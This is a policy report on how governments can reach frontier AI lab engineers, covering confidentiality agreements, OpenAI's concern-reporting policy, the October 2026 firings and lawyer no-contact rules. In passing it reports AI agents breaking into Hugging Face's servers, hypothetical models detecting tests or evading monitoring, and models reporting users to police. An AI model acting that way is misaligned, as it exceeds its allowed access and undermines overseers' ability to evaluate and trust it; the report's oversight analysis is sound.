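# Government access to the technical staff of frontier AI companies: company restrictions, legal limits and possible arrangements

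## How governments learn what lab staff know

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs' technical staff, the researchers and engineers who train, test and secure these models, have most of the detailed knowledge about them, but executives, lawyers and policy staff normally speak for the company. Governments that want to oversee the technology can read what a lab publishes, test its models and meet its leaders. They can also try to talk to the technical staff, which is harder. The difficulty depends on law, contracts and habit, which people often confuse with one another.

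The difficulty is fairly new. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) points out that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology and that the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, whereas private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning. A government that builds a technology employs the people who understand it, but the people who understand AI work for a handful of companies. Labs share information with federal agencies under voluntary arrangements, which Egan and colleagues expect will be too weak as the labs come to have more to lose from openness.

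### The bodies that want to hear from staff

In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Trump's second term, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

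CAISI is part of NIST, the national standards institute, and is not a regulator. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as its work in this field, but not enforcement. Labs provide models for testing voluntarily. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre's summary, the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks companies for up to thirty days' access to their most advanced models before release and explicitly does not require a licence. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

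Other parts of the same department can give orders. Ten days after that executive order, Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models. *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Such a directive controls who may use a model but does not require engineers to answer questions.

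The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests by agreement with companies and does not regulate them. UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, so it can cite legal duties when it wants something from a lab. It still relies on cooperation, however. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed its code of practice follow it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust".

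Other government bodies have no specific responsibility for AI. Investigators, such as the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, enforce general law and turn to a lab when they suspect a breach. Legislatures can call witnesses and write new rules, but they get much of their information second-hand. For example, the Associated Press reported that in August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed.

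Senior-level contact between governments and AI companies tends to run through executives. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), in October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group under the Director of National Intelligence, and government officials have since met company leaders to discuss next steps on a voluntary safety accord. The companies promised internal monitoring teams and outside auditors by the end of the year. Executives can make such promises for their companies, but they are less likely than technical staff to know what went wrong in a recent training run.

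### What staff know that documents and tests miss

Lab staff usually find out what a model can do before anyone else. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) base much of their argument on this in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a paper on how the US government might detect AI-related threats early. When they wrote, Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government that they planned to train a very capable model and to share the results of their safety tests. But if an engineer noticed during ordinary work, halfway through training, that the model had become alarmingly good at AI research, the order did not require anyone to report it, because no formal test had taken place. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirements it did contain.

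Outside testing also leaves a gap. Wasil and colleagues warned that the American and British institutes might never see the versions that labs run internally without safeguards, since access is voluntary. This problem may have eased a little, because CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover models with safeguards reduced or disabled, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree*. But the people who use an internal model every day will still know things about it that a visiting team cannot learn in thirty days.

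Test results may also be less reliable than they appear. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking can pass a check even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads the whole sequence of steps will notice. Lab staff may well have read it. In one of Wasil and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model can tell when it is being tested, and its developers fear that this will spoil later evaluations. A summary for officials could include the test scores but omit the developers' concern.

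Safety decisions are even harder to reconstruct from documents. In another of the scenarios, a company plans to publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run it. The model does well in safety tests, but some of the scientists think that users will find a way round the safeguards. Others disagree, and the executives side with them. An outsider later sees that the model passed its tests and was released. Only the people who were there know that the scientists disagreed and how strong the overruled group's case was.

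These stories are invented and are presented only as plausible. The evidence from real labs is patchier. In 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of what insiders can disclose. The signatories wrote that labs hold a good deal of non-public information about capabilities, protective measures and risk levels, that they have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

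Experience elsewhere supports this. Over 90% of the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The sample includes only people who came forward, so it doesn't show how many insiders had nothing useful to tell or kept quiet about what they knew.

Governments have reasons not to rely too heavily on what staff tell them. An engineer who knows her own part of the system may misjudge the rest. Staff may also exaggerate problems because of a grievance, play them down because they own a lot of company stock, or simply lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes interviews among the ways to check whether researchers are obeying a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but adds that better lie detection would make them more credible, which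 implies that an interview alone proves little. That seems right, and it suggests using interviews mainly to find out which logs and documents to request.

### The 2024 proposal for regular interviews

Wasil and colleagues recommended that a government agency interview employees of frontier labs on a regular schedule. They named two possible interviewers: the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI then was, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The interviewees would be researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. The officials would ask about:

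- the most impressive capabilities the staff have seen
- how far AI is speeding up research and development
- which capabilities look most worrying for national security
- the company's safety plans and its safety culture

The question about research speed matters most for the paper's gravest scenario, in which AI systems accelerate the development of their successors until the developer loses control. Few outsiders could measure that acceleration, but the staff whose work is getting faster have at least a rough idea of it.

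The proposal is modelled on nuclear security and aviation, where auditors already use interviews to assess safety. It cites Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on gathering inspection information through interviews, and material from the Federal Aviation Administration. It also suggests placing auditors inside labs, like the nuclear industry's resident inspectors. Auditors could use the same interview techniques at labs, but their authority to question staff would have to come from somewhere else. Nuclear plants and airlines need a licence or certificate from the agency whose inspectors question them, whereas no lab needs one from CAISI.

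The authors refer readers to a companion paper from the same year for more on the interviews, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews*, by Wasil, Berglund, Reed, Plueckebaum and Smith. A semi-structured interview starts from a prepared list of questions and leaves the interviewer free to follow up on unexpected answers. This format suits a field in which officials may not know beforehand what to ask.

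*AI Emergency Preparedness* leaves most of the legal design open. Wasil and colleagues do not say whether an employee could decline an interview, whether a company lawyer could attend, whether the employer would learn who had said what, or what an official could do with an answer that revealed a breach of the law. Those choices would probably determine how much officials learned from the interviews.

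Some researchers talk to outsiders when the terms are favourable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. At least seven were research scientists at frontier companies, and at least four more had left one. The questions covered the automation of AI research, how companies make deployment decisions, and what red lines regulators might draw. The interviewers promised anonymity and did not work for a government, so it is unclear whether the same people would speak as freely to someone from the Commerce Department about their own employer's unreleased model.

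UK AISI has tried something similar through an intermediary. It paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to ask AI researchers why their predictions about automated AI research differ and how they would evaluate the relevant capabilities, according to the institute's cross-post of Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Researchers probably find it easier to speak to an intermediary. However, the interviews were about the field as a whole, and a government that wants to know what is happening inside a particular lab this month needs a different kind of conversation.

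Wasil and colleagues distinguish detecting a threat from escalating it and responding to it, and interviews help only with detection. An official who hears something alarming may not know whom to tell, or may tell a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. Interviews also take staff time. Monthly talks with one researcher at each of five labs come to sixty a year, before anyone has checked a claim or written a memo. That workload would be minor for a large regulator but might be noticeable for CAISI.

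### Five kinds of contact

"Talking to the government" can mean at least five different things. In outline, and with a good deal of variation between statutes, they work like this:

| Kind of contact | Who starts it | Who may refuse | Who may attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal conversation | Either side | Either side | Anyone the two of them accept |
| Voluntary interview | Usually the official | The employee and the company | Whoever the parties agree on; a company may make its own presence a condition |
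| Protected disclosure | The employee | The employer has no veto; the agency may decline to act | The employee, the official and, if the employee wishes, a lawyer of her own |
| Inspection interview | An inspector with a legal right of entry | The company cannot lawfully shut the inspector out; the employee's right to stay silent depends on the regime | Depends on the regime |
| Compelled testimony | An agency, court or legislature with power to demand it | Nobody outright, though a witness can claim a privilege or challenge the demand | Usually the witness's lawyer; others only if the rules allow |

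There is no sharp line between informal conversations and voluntary interviews. A CAISI scientist who chats with an engineer after a conference talk is having an informal conversation. If he writes to her a week later with a list of questions from his agency, he is asking for a voluntary interview, and she will probably feel she should tell her employer.

Companies can also be under pressure to comply with voluntary requests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that Anthropic could in theory have ignored one White House request, but that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. A request to interview staff could create similar pressure.

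In a protected disclosure, the worker approaches the official, and the law forbids the employer to retaliate if the statute covers the report. The Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Inspectors in some fields routinely interview staff. The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility personnel, a precedent that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites for AI. Representatives of the inspected state are present at those interviews, whereas American workplace-safety inspectors may question an employee in private. A right to interview staff therefore does not by itself give officials direct access, meaning that they choose whom to speak to and the company neither screens the answers nor sits in.

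Compelled testimony is the only one of the five in which a person can ordinarily face a legal penalty just for staying silent. The government may compel it with a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is an agency's compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. A witness may still decline to incriminate herself, and privilege protects confidential communications between a client, including a company, and its lawyers. Who may attend varies here too, and before a federal grand jury even the witness's own lawyer has to wait outside.

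No general US law seems to forbid an official from talking to a lab researcher, and a standards institute could hardly work under such a ban, since it needs to talk to the industry's engineers. The restrictions depend instead on the kind of contact, the official's job and the company's own rules. For example, three officials might want to ask an engineer the same question, such as whether the lab's newest model has tried to evade monitoring.

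A CAISI scientist can question lab staff but cannot compel them to answer. A government lawyer investigating a lab must consider the no-contact rule (ABA Model Rule 4.2), a professional ethics rule that bars lawyers from discussing a matter with a person represented in it unless that person's lawyer consents or the law authorises the contact. When the client is a company, the rule can cover some of its employees. An official who wants to ask ten or more people outside government the same questions may first need clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even if answering is voluntary.

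The engineer may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract between her and the company. The official is not a party to it and breaks no general law by asking her questions, but the engineer could lose her job or be sued if she answers.

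## How labs restrict what their staff may say to officials

Labs use more than confidentiality agreements to control what their engineers tell outsiders. They also require approval for some outside contact, choose who answers questions, limit what each employee can see, look for leakers and fire people. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because it has published more of its rules than its rivals and the press has often reported its disputes with staff. Other labs may well be stricter or looser.

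### Confidentiality agreements and the 2024 dispute

A frontier lab's confidentiality (or nondisclosure) agreement could cover nearly everything an official would want to ask an engineer, such as what an unreleased model can do or which safety tests it failed. Fear of losing a job probably keeps more people quiet than fear of a lawsuit does, but the agreement still binds them after they leave. When OpenAI (2026) announced its latest rules on raising concerns, it noted that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure.

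OpenAI's exit agreements used to go much further. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the company pressed departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms, and anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The non-disparagement clause had no end date, and someone who signed could have broken it by criticising OpenAI even on the basis of published facts. OpenAI apologised soon after the news broke in May 2024 and promised not to enforce the terms.

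In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because securities law restricts agreements that impede reports to the agency. In a press release for the whistleblowers' lawyers, Luskin (2024) called the contracts illegal and asserted that they blocked employees from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators. The whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that staff needed the company's permission before any contact with regulators.

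OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, according to a Washington Post report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The two claims are compatible, because a policy can allow what a contract appears to forbid. An employee who reads both documents has to guess which one the company will follow. Grassley (2024), a US senator who has campaigned against restrictive agreements for over a decade, raised a similar concern in an August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that the agreements "may be stifling" disclosures to regulators. It is hard to know how much they did, because nobody can count the disclosures that staff decided not to make.

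OpenAI responded to the publicity of May 2024 by dropping non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. By October 2024, OpenAI (2024) had a written policy that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns to agencies that enforce the law, giving them documents or communicating with them. The ordinary duty of confidentiality still covered everything else.

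### Approval and routing

An approval rule limits whom an employee may talk to, even about things that are not secret. The best example is Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, he said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from reading a model's written reasoning. By his account, the permission covered one person and one subject, and he still took the company's secrets out of the proposal before sharing it.

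OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, alongside unauthorised disclosure to third parties (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who has permission to talk to someone could therefore still break the rules by using her own phone.

These rules don't single out officials. OpenAI does not explain in the policy when an engineer may have an ordinary conversation with a government scientist, and other labs have published even less. An engineer who was unsure would probably ask her manager, so the company would know about the conversation before it happened.

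Some companies let staff share more by default with particular outsiders. Anthropic has told its staff that they should share information with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, except for certain categories such as model architectures. A list of exceptions is much easier to follow than having to ask permission each time. But Anthropic wrote this list for an evaluator with a contract, so it doesn't help a Commerce Department official who calls with a question.

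Routing means that the company chooses who answers officials. All the large labs employ policy staff to deal with governments, but that doesn't show whether an engineer may bypass them. The public evidence about routing is mostly indirect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of very capable AI. He was complaining about publication, and although the same teams probably take at least as much interest in what researchers tell regulators, this is a guess.

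There is better evidence of how OpenAI handled an outside investigation. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. OpenAI assigned a researcher, Tomek Korbak, as the main technical contact. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. An official who asked for a briefing might similarly get one approved engineer to talk to, within limits an executive had already set.

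### What each employee can see

Labs can also restrict what staff tell officials by limiting what staff know. If system permissions let only one team open the files on a new model's design, other employees cannot describe the design accurately, even if they are willing to. OpenAI's policy treats improper system access, bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data as security misconduct.

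Outsiders know very little about what information labs keep from their own staff. The Journal described the designs of OpenAI's models as among its most closely guarded secrets, which implies that many employees cannot see them. Internal restrictions can also fail. Jasmine Wang, a third researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, still had access to an executive's inbox, which she had once needed for work. She says that she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and that nobody did.

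Compartments within a company make an official's choice of interviewee more important. A safety researcher may have read thousands of pages of a model's reasoning without knowing how the company changed the training process last month. If she says she doesn't know about the change, she may be telling the truth, and the official has to find a colleague who does. A company that chooses the interviewee can withhold information by sending someone who doesn't have it, without asking anyone to lie.

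### Phones, Signal and the dismissals of October 2026

Companies sometimes extend enforcement to employees' own devices. The Journal reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's security team called Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with an outside researcher. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

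The outside researcher, Greenblatt, worked for a non-profit, not a government, and no published account includes an allegation that the three spoke improperly to an official. The case is still relevant to officials' access because it is the most detailed public example of a lab taking action over unapproved contact.

On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company had opened an investigation into the leak, and its investigators told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt was the source. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything confidential to The Information. He also had a legitimate reason to be in touch with OpenAI, because METR had hired him to help read the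 logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says the two of them communicated on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal.

The three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives their accounts of the dismissals. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, her access to the executive's email. She told the Journal that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and shared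 its contents with nobody.

OpenAI says it fired all three for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and not for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a statement that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved using Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

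Outsiders can't settle the dispute between OpenAI and the researchers. OpenAI has published no evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private, a policy that is reasonable but also convenient for the company. The researchers can describe only what the company told them, and they have an obvious interest in which account is believed. Both sides seem to agree that an unapproved channel played some part. Korbak points out that people all over Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as basic security. But these messages also destroy the record that would show whether he leaked anything, so a company investigating a leak would understandably dislike them.

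Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang fears that staff will not tell auditors what is really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage such contact if staff can't tell which conversations broke the rules. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors.

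OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before, in a case that also didn't involve officials. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of whom had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

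### What the published policies allow

OpenAI's policy would have protected Balesni if he had reported a safety concern to the SEC instead of discussing one with Greenblatt. Under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify OpenAI first. The company promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a concern in good faith, and its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolating a person at work.

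The policy names the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and Congress. It also covers any other government body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. Its example for California is the state attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and breaches of the state's frontier AI law. The 2024 version did not mention Congress.

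OpenAI also widened the range of concerns that staff can raise. In 2024 its policy covered AI safety only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy, and the company referred concerns about product launches or the research roadmap to the team in charge of them. The current policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no law addresses the danger. This includes concerns about weak safeguards and new risks from a model's growing abilities.

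It is less clear that she can take that concern to CAISI, which enforces no laws and may have no statutory authority to receive such reports. OpenAI's list of outside authorities begins with the word "include", so a lawyer could argue that other agencies count. Still, the policy does not clearly cover CAISI, the government body most likely to understand the problem, so an engineer who wants to be safe might have to report a strange training result to the attorney general's hotline instead.

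OpenAI treats taking its documents outside the company's IT systems as theft, unless the law protects doing so. An engineer who wants to show an official a training log must judge for herself whether the law protects her.

Ordinary conversation is even further from what the policy protects. Suppose a CAISI scientist asks an engineer how her team measures whether a model can detect that it is being tested. The policy protects people who report concerns or take part in an investigation. The engineer is doing neither, so the normal confidentiality rules apply. Most questions in regular interviews like those Wasil and colleagues proposed would probably be like this.

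The other four companies' policies can't be read as closely. In June 2026, AIWI's *AI Companies* listed OpenAI as the only one of the five with a public policy and reporting system. The others had disclosed something about their arrangements but not the policies themselves.

| Company | Full policy public? | Government bodies named | Lawful AI safety concerns | Ordinary talk with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
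| OpenAI | Yes | SEC, labour and employment agencies, Congress, California attorney general | Covered | No provision |
| Anthropic | No | Unknown, though the company reports that it protects external reporting | Internal channels accept them | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic has revealed the most of the four. It describes three internal channels for safety concerns and said in a survey that its private policy protects staff who report externally, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that by December 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish the policy, so the table may already be out of date, or soon will be. When the institute asked xAI why its policy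 was private, the company answered that it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). This is a weak reason, since every company's staff policy applies to its own staff, and people deciding whether to join xAI might want to read it.

An unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign asking AI companies to publish their policies, according to The Information. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises OpenAI's revised policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. That may well be true, but few other companies had published policies to compare it with.

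### Why companies want to control contact

The companies have real reasons for these restrictions, the most straightforward being to protect trade secrets. A new model design can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an engineer can give away the main idea in a sentence. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a lab that let staff discuss its designs freely could weaken its position in court. This argument is strongest for architectures and training methods. It is weaker for the information officials may need most urgently, such as whether a model has tried to evade monitoring, because an engineer can often describe what a model did without explaining how to build it.

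Security is a related reason. OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's implications for US national security. According to The Free Press Journal, authorities arrested a Saudi national a few weeks before the October dismissals for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Engineers can't easily tell whether a caller who claims to work for the government really does, and a hacker could steal a real official's notes of what they said. A lab could address much of this worry by checking the official's identity and holding the interview in a secure room, without sending a lawyer or reading the answers first.

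Companies also want to give regulators one consistent account. An engineer may be wrong about a system that another team built, and a regulator may treat her remark as the company's position. If two employees give different answers only because they worked on different parts of the model, the company can still look as if it is hiding something. But officials sometimes need to hear about disagreements among staff. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a single agreed account would leave out the most useful fact, which is that scientists disagreed and were overruled.

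Candour can damage a company's reputation even when everyone reports the facts accurately. Egan and colleagues cite Anthropic, which was criticised after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Several other leading models later showed similar behaviour in tests. For a while Anthropic looked worse than its competitors because it had looked for the problem and published what it found. After such an experience, a company may want its communications team to see new findings before a regulator does.

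The last reason is liability. If an employee tells an agency about a danger and the model later causes harm, a plaintiff can use the conversation to show that the company knew. The agency might also decide that new rules are needed. Egan and colleagues report that one frontier developer received legal advice against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, because of the possible liability and regulatory consequences.

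The evidence for that report is thin. It comes from an interview with one participant in a roundtable on May 30, 2025, held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Egan and colleagues don't name the developer or the lawyers, and they cite no document. It is also unclear whether the developer followed the advice. The lawyers' view can't have been the general one in the industry, since Anthropic had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, on nuclear risks since early 2024.

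The advice is still plausible, because a careful lawyer might give it if her only job were to limit the company's legal exposure. She would not have to weigh how the public would benefit if an official learned about a weapons risk early. Executives could overrule her, but an engineer at that company who was willing to help the government would have had to persuade them first.

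## When company lawyers must be asked first

A lab's lawyers influence contact between staff and officials mostly by advising the company. The no-contact rule also lets them block some conversations, but it restricts only other lawyers. If a lab has hired a lawyer for an investigation, a government lawyer generally needs consent from the lab's lawyer before discussing the investigation with certain employees. An employee who is willing to talk can't waive the rule on the company's behalf.

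The American Bar Association (ABA) writes a model text of the rule, and each state adopts its own version and disciplines lawyers who break it. Minnesota uses the ABA's wording. According to the official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.2 Communication with Person Represented by Counsel*, the rule protects people who have a lawyer from overreaching by other lawyers, from interference with their own lawyer's work, and from giving away information without legal advice. This reasoning makes good sense for a tenant whose landlord's lawyer phones her, but it fits less well when an engineer at a frontier lab with plenty of lawyers wants to talk.

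### Six conditions

A conversation breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. A lawyer takes part in it on behalf of a client. A government lawyer's client is usually her agency or the United States.
2. The other person has a lawyer. If the "person" is a company, the rule extends to some of its employees.
3. That lawyer represents the person in the matter under discussion.
4. The government lawyer knows this.
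5. The other side's lawyer has not consented.
6. No law or court order authorises the conversation.

Every lab has in-house lawyers, but that does not put its staff off limits on every subject. *Communications with Represented Persons*, an archived Department of Justice guide from 2005, advises federal prosecutors that no lawyer can assert a "blanket representation" of a client on all matters. A government lawyer in a dispute with a lab over its advertising could therefore ask an engineer about an unrelated security incident, at least until the lab hired counsel for that too.

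California's official comment, in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 4. Transactions with Persons Other than Clients*, extends the rule beyond litigation. If a CAISI lawyer were negotiating a testing agreement with a lab's lawyers, she would probably need their consent to discuss the terms with the lab's head of research.

The rule applies only if the government lawyer actually knows that the company has a lawyer for the matter, but a disciplinary body can infer this knowledge from the circumstances. After a well-publicised incident, few people would believe that she thought the company had no lawyer. If she learns of the lawyer during a conversation, she has to end it. She can't stay and listen, because the Department of Justice guide treats just listening as communication.

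### Which employees the rule covers

The ABA's comment on organisations puts three groups of current employees off limits. The first is people who supervise, direct or regularly consult with the company's lawyer about the matter. At a lab, this might include the head of safety if she is helping the lawyers prepare the company's response to an investigation. The second is people who can bind the company in the matter, such as an executive who could agree to a settlement.

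Most arguments about technical staff are likely to concern the third group, employees whose acts or omissions may be imputed to the company, making it legally liable for them. An engineer who switched off a safeguard may belong to this group, but a colleague who only watched her do it probably doesn't, even if he remembers the event better. Before an investigation has established the facts, it can be hard to tell who belongs to the group, and the company's lawyers have an incentive to interpret "may be imputed" broadly.

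A government lawyer doesn't need to ask the company's lawyers before contacting former employees. The usual explanation is that people who have left no longer instruct the company's lawyers or make commitments for it. That explanation is incomplete, since a court can still hold the company liable for what they did while they worked there, but it does clearly separate current from former employees. Balesni, Korbak and Wang have left OpenAI, so a government lawyer could call any of them without asking OpenAI's lawyers, though if they have their own lawyers, she would have to ask those lawyers first. She must still avoid privileged information, and the three are still bound by their duties of confidentiality.

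California's version is especially relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. It covers all current officers, directors and "managing agents", meaning people with substantial discretion over decisions that set company policy. It covers other current employees only when the conversation concerns their own acts or omissions and those may bind the company or make it liable.

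A California appeals court applied this test in *Doe v. Superior Court* (2019). A woman was suing a college for sexual harassment, and her lawyer contacted another employee whom the same person had allegedly harassed. The college persuaded the trial court to disqualify the lawyer. The appeals court reversed because the second employee was a witness and the conversation was not about anything she had done that could make the college liable.

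Washington, D.C., where many federal agencies have their lawyers, is more permissive still. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.2* requires the company lawyer's consent only for contact with employees who can bind the organisation in the representation, for example by deciding whether to settle. A lawyer may approach any other employee without consent, but if the company is an adverse party, she must first identify herself and say that she represents its opponent. A Washington lawyer who wants to question an engineer in San Francisco therefore has to work out which jurisdiction's rule applies, and a cautious one will probably follow the stricter rule.

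Another California rule, Rule 4.3(b), could restrict a lawyer even when the no-contact rule does not. When she speaks for a client to someone who has no lawyer, she may not seek confidential information that she should know the person cannot reveal without violating a duty to someone else. An engineer's confidentiality agreement with a lab creates such a duty. The lawyer could argue that the law entitles her to the information, and she would probably be right where a whistleblower statute overrides the agreement. The answer is less clear for an ordinary question about an unreleased model.

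### How the rule reaches government lawyers

Federal prosecutors have often tried to avoid state ethics rules. In *United States v. Talao*, an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers California, Politz (2000) describes the "Thornburgh Memorandum", in which the Justice Department exempted its own lawyers from those rules. A later regulation (Federal Register, 1994) generally allowed investigative contact with "represented persons", who had a lawyer but had not yet been charged or sued by the government. It prohibited most contact with "represented parties", who had a lawyer and had already been charged or sued.

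Congress rejected this approach in 1998. Section 530B of the U.S. Code, *Ethical standards for attorneys for the Government*, requires federal government attorneys to follow the ethics rules of each state where they work, as other lawyers there must. The section defines these attorneys by reference to Justice Department regulations and mainly covers that department, but lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission or the Commerce Department are still bound by the rules of the bar that licenses them. The Justice Department's own regulation applies the duty to civil as well as criminal investigations (Gillers, 2026, *Regulation of Lawyers*), so its lawyers can't avoid the rule by treating an AI incident as a civil matter.

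In March 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) proposed to review bar complaints against its lawyers before those lawyers take part in a state's investigation, which would change how states enforce these duties. It argues that activists have "weaponized" the complaints process. Critics quoted in WKNO's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026) say the proposal would weaken one of the last independent checks on government lawyers and would violate the 1998 law. The proposal would not change the no-contact rule, but prosecutors might worry less about breaking it.

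Government lawyers also have a large exception, although its exact scope is uncertain. The rule allows contact that is "authorized by law". According to the ABA's comment, this may include investigative activities by government lawyers or their agents before criminal or civil enforcement proceedings begin. According to California's comment, which is more definite, prosecutors and other government lawyers conducting legitimate investigations may contact people who have lawyers, within the limits of other law.

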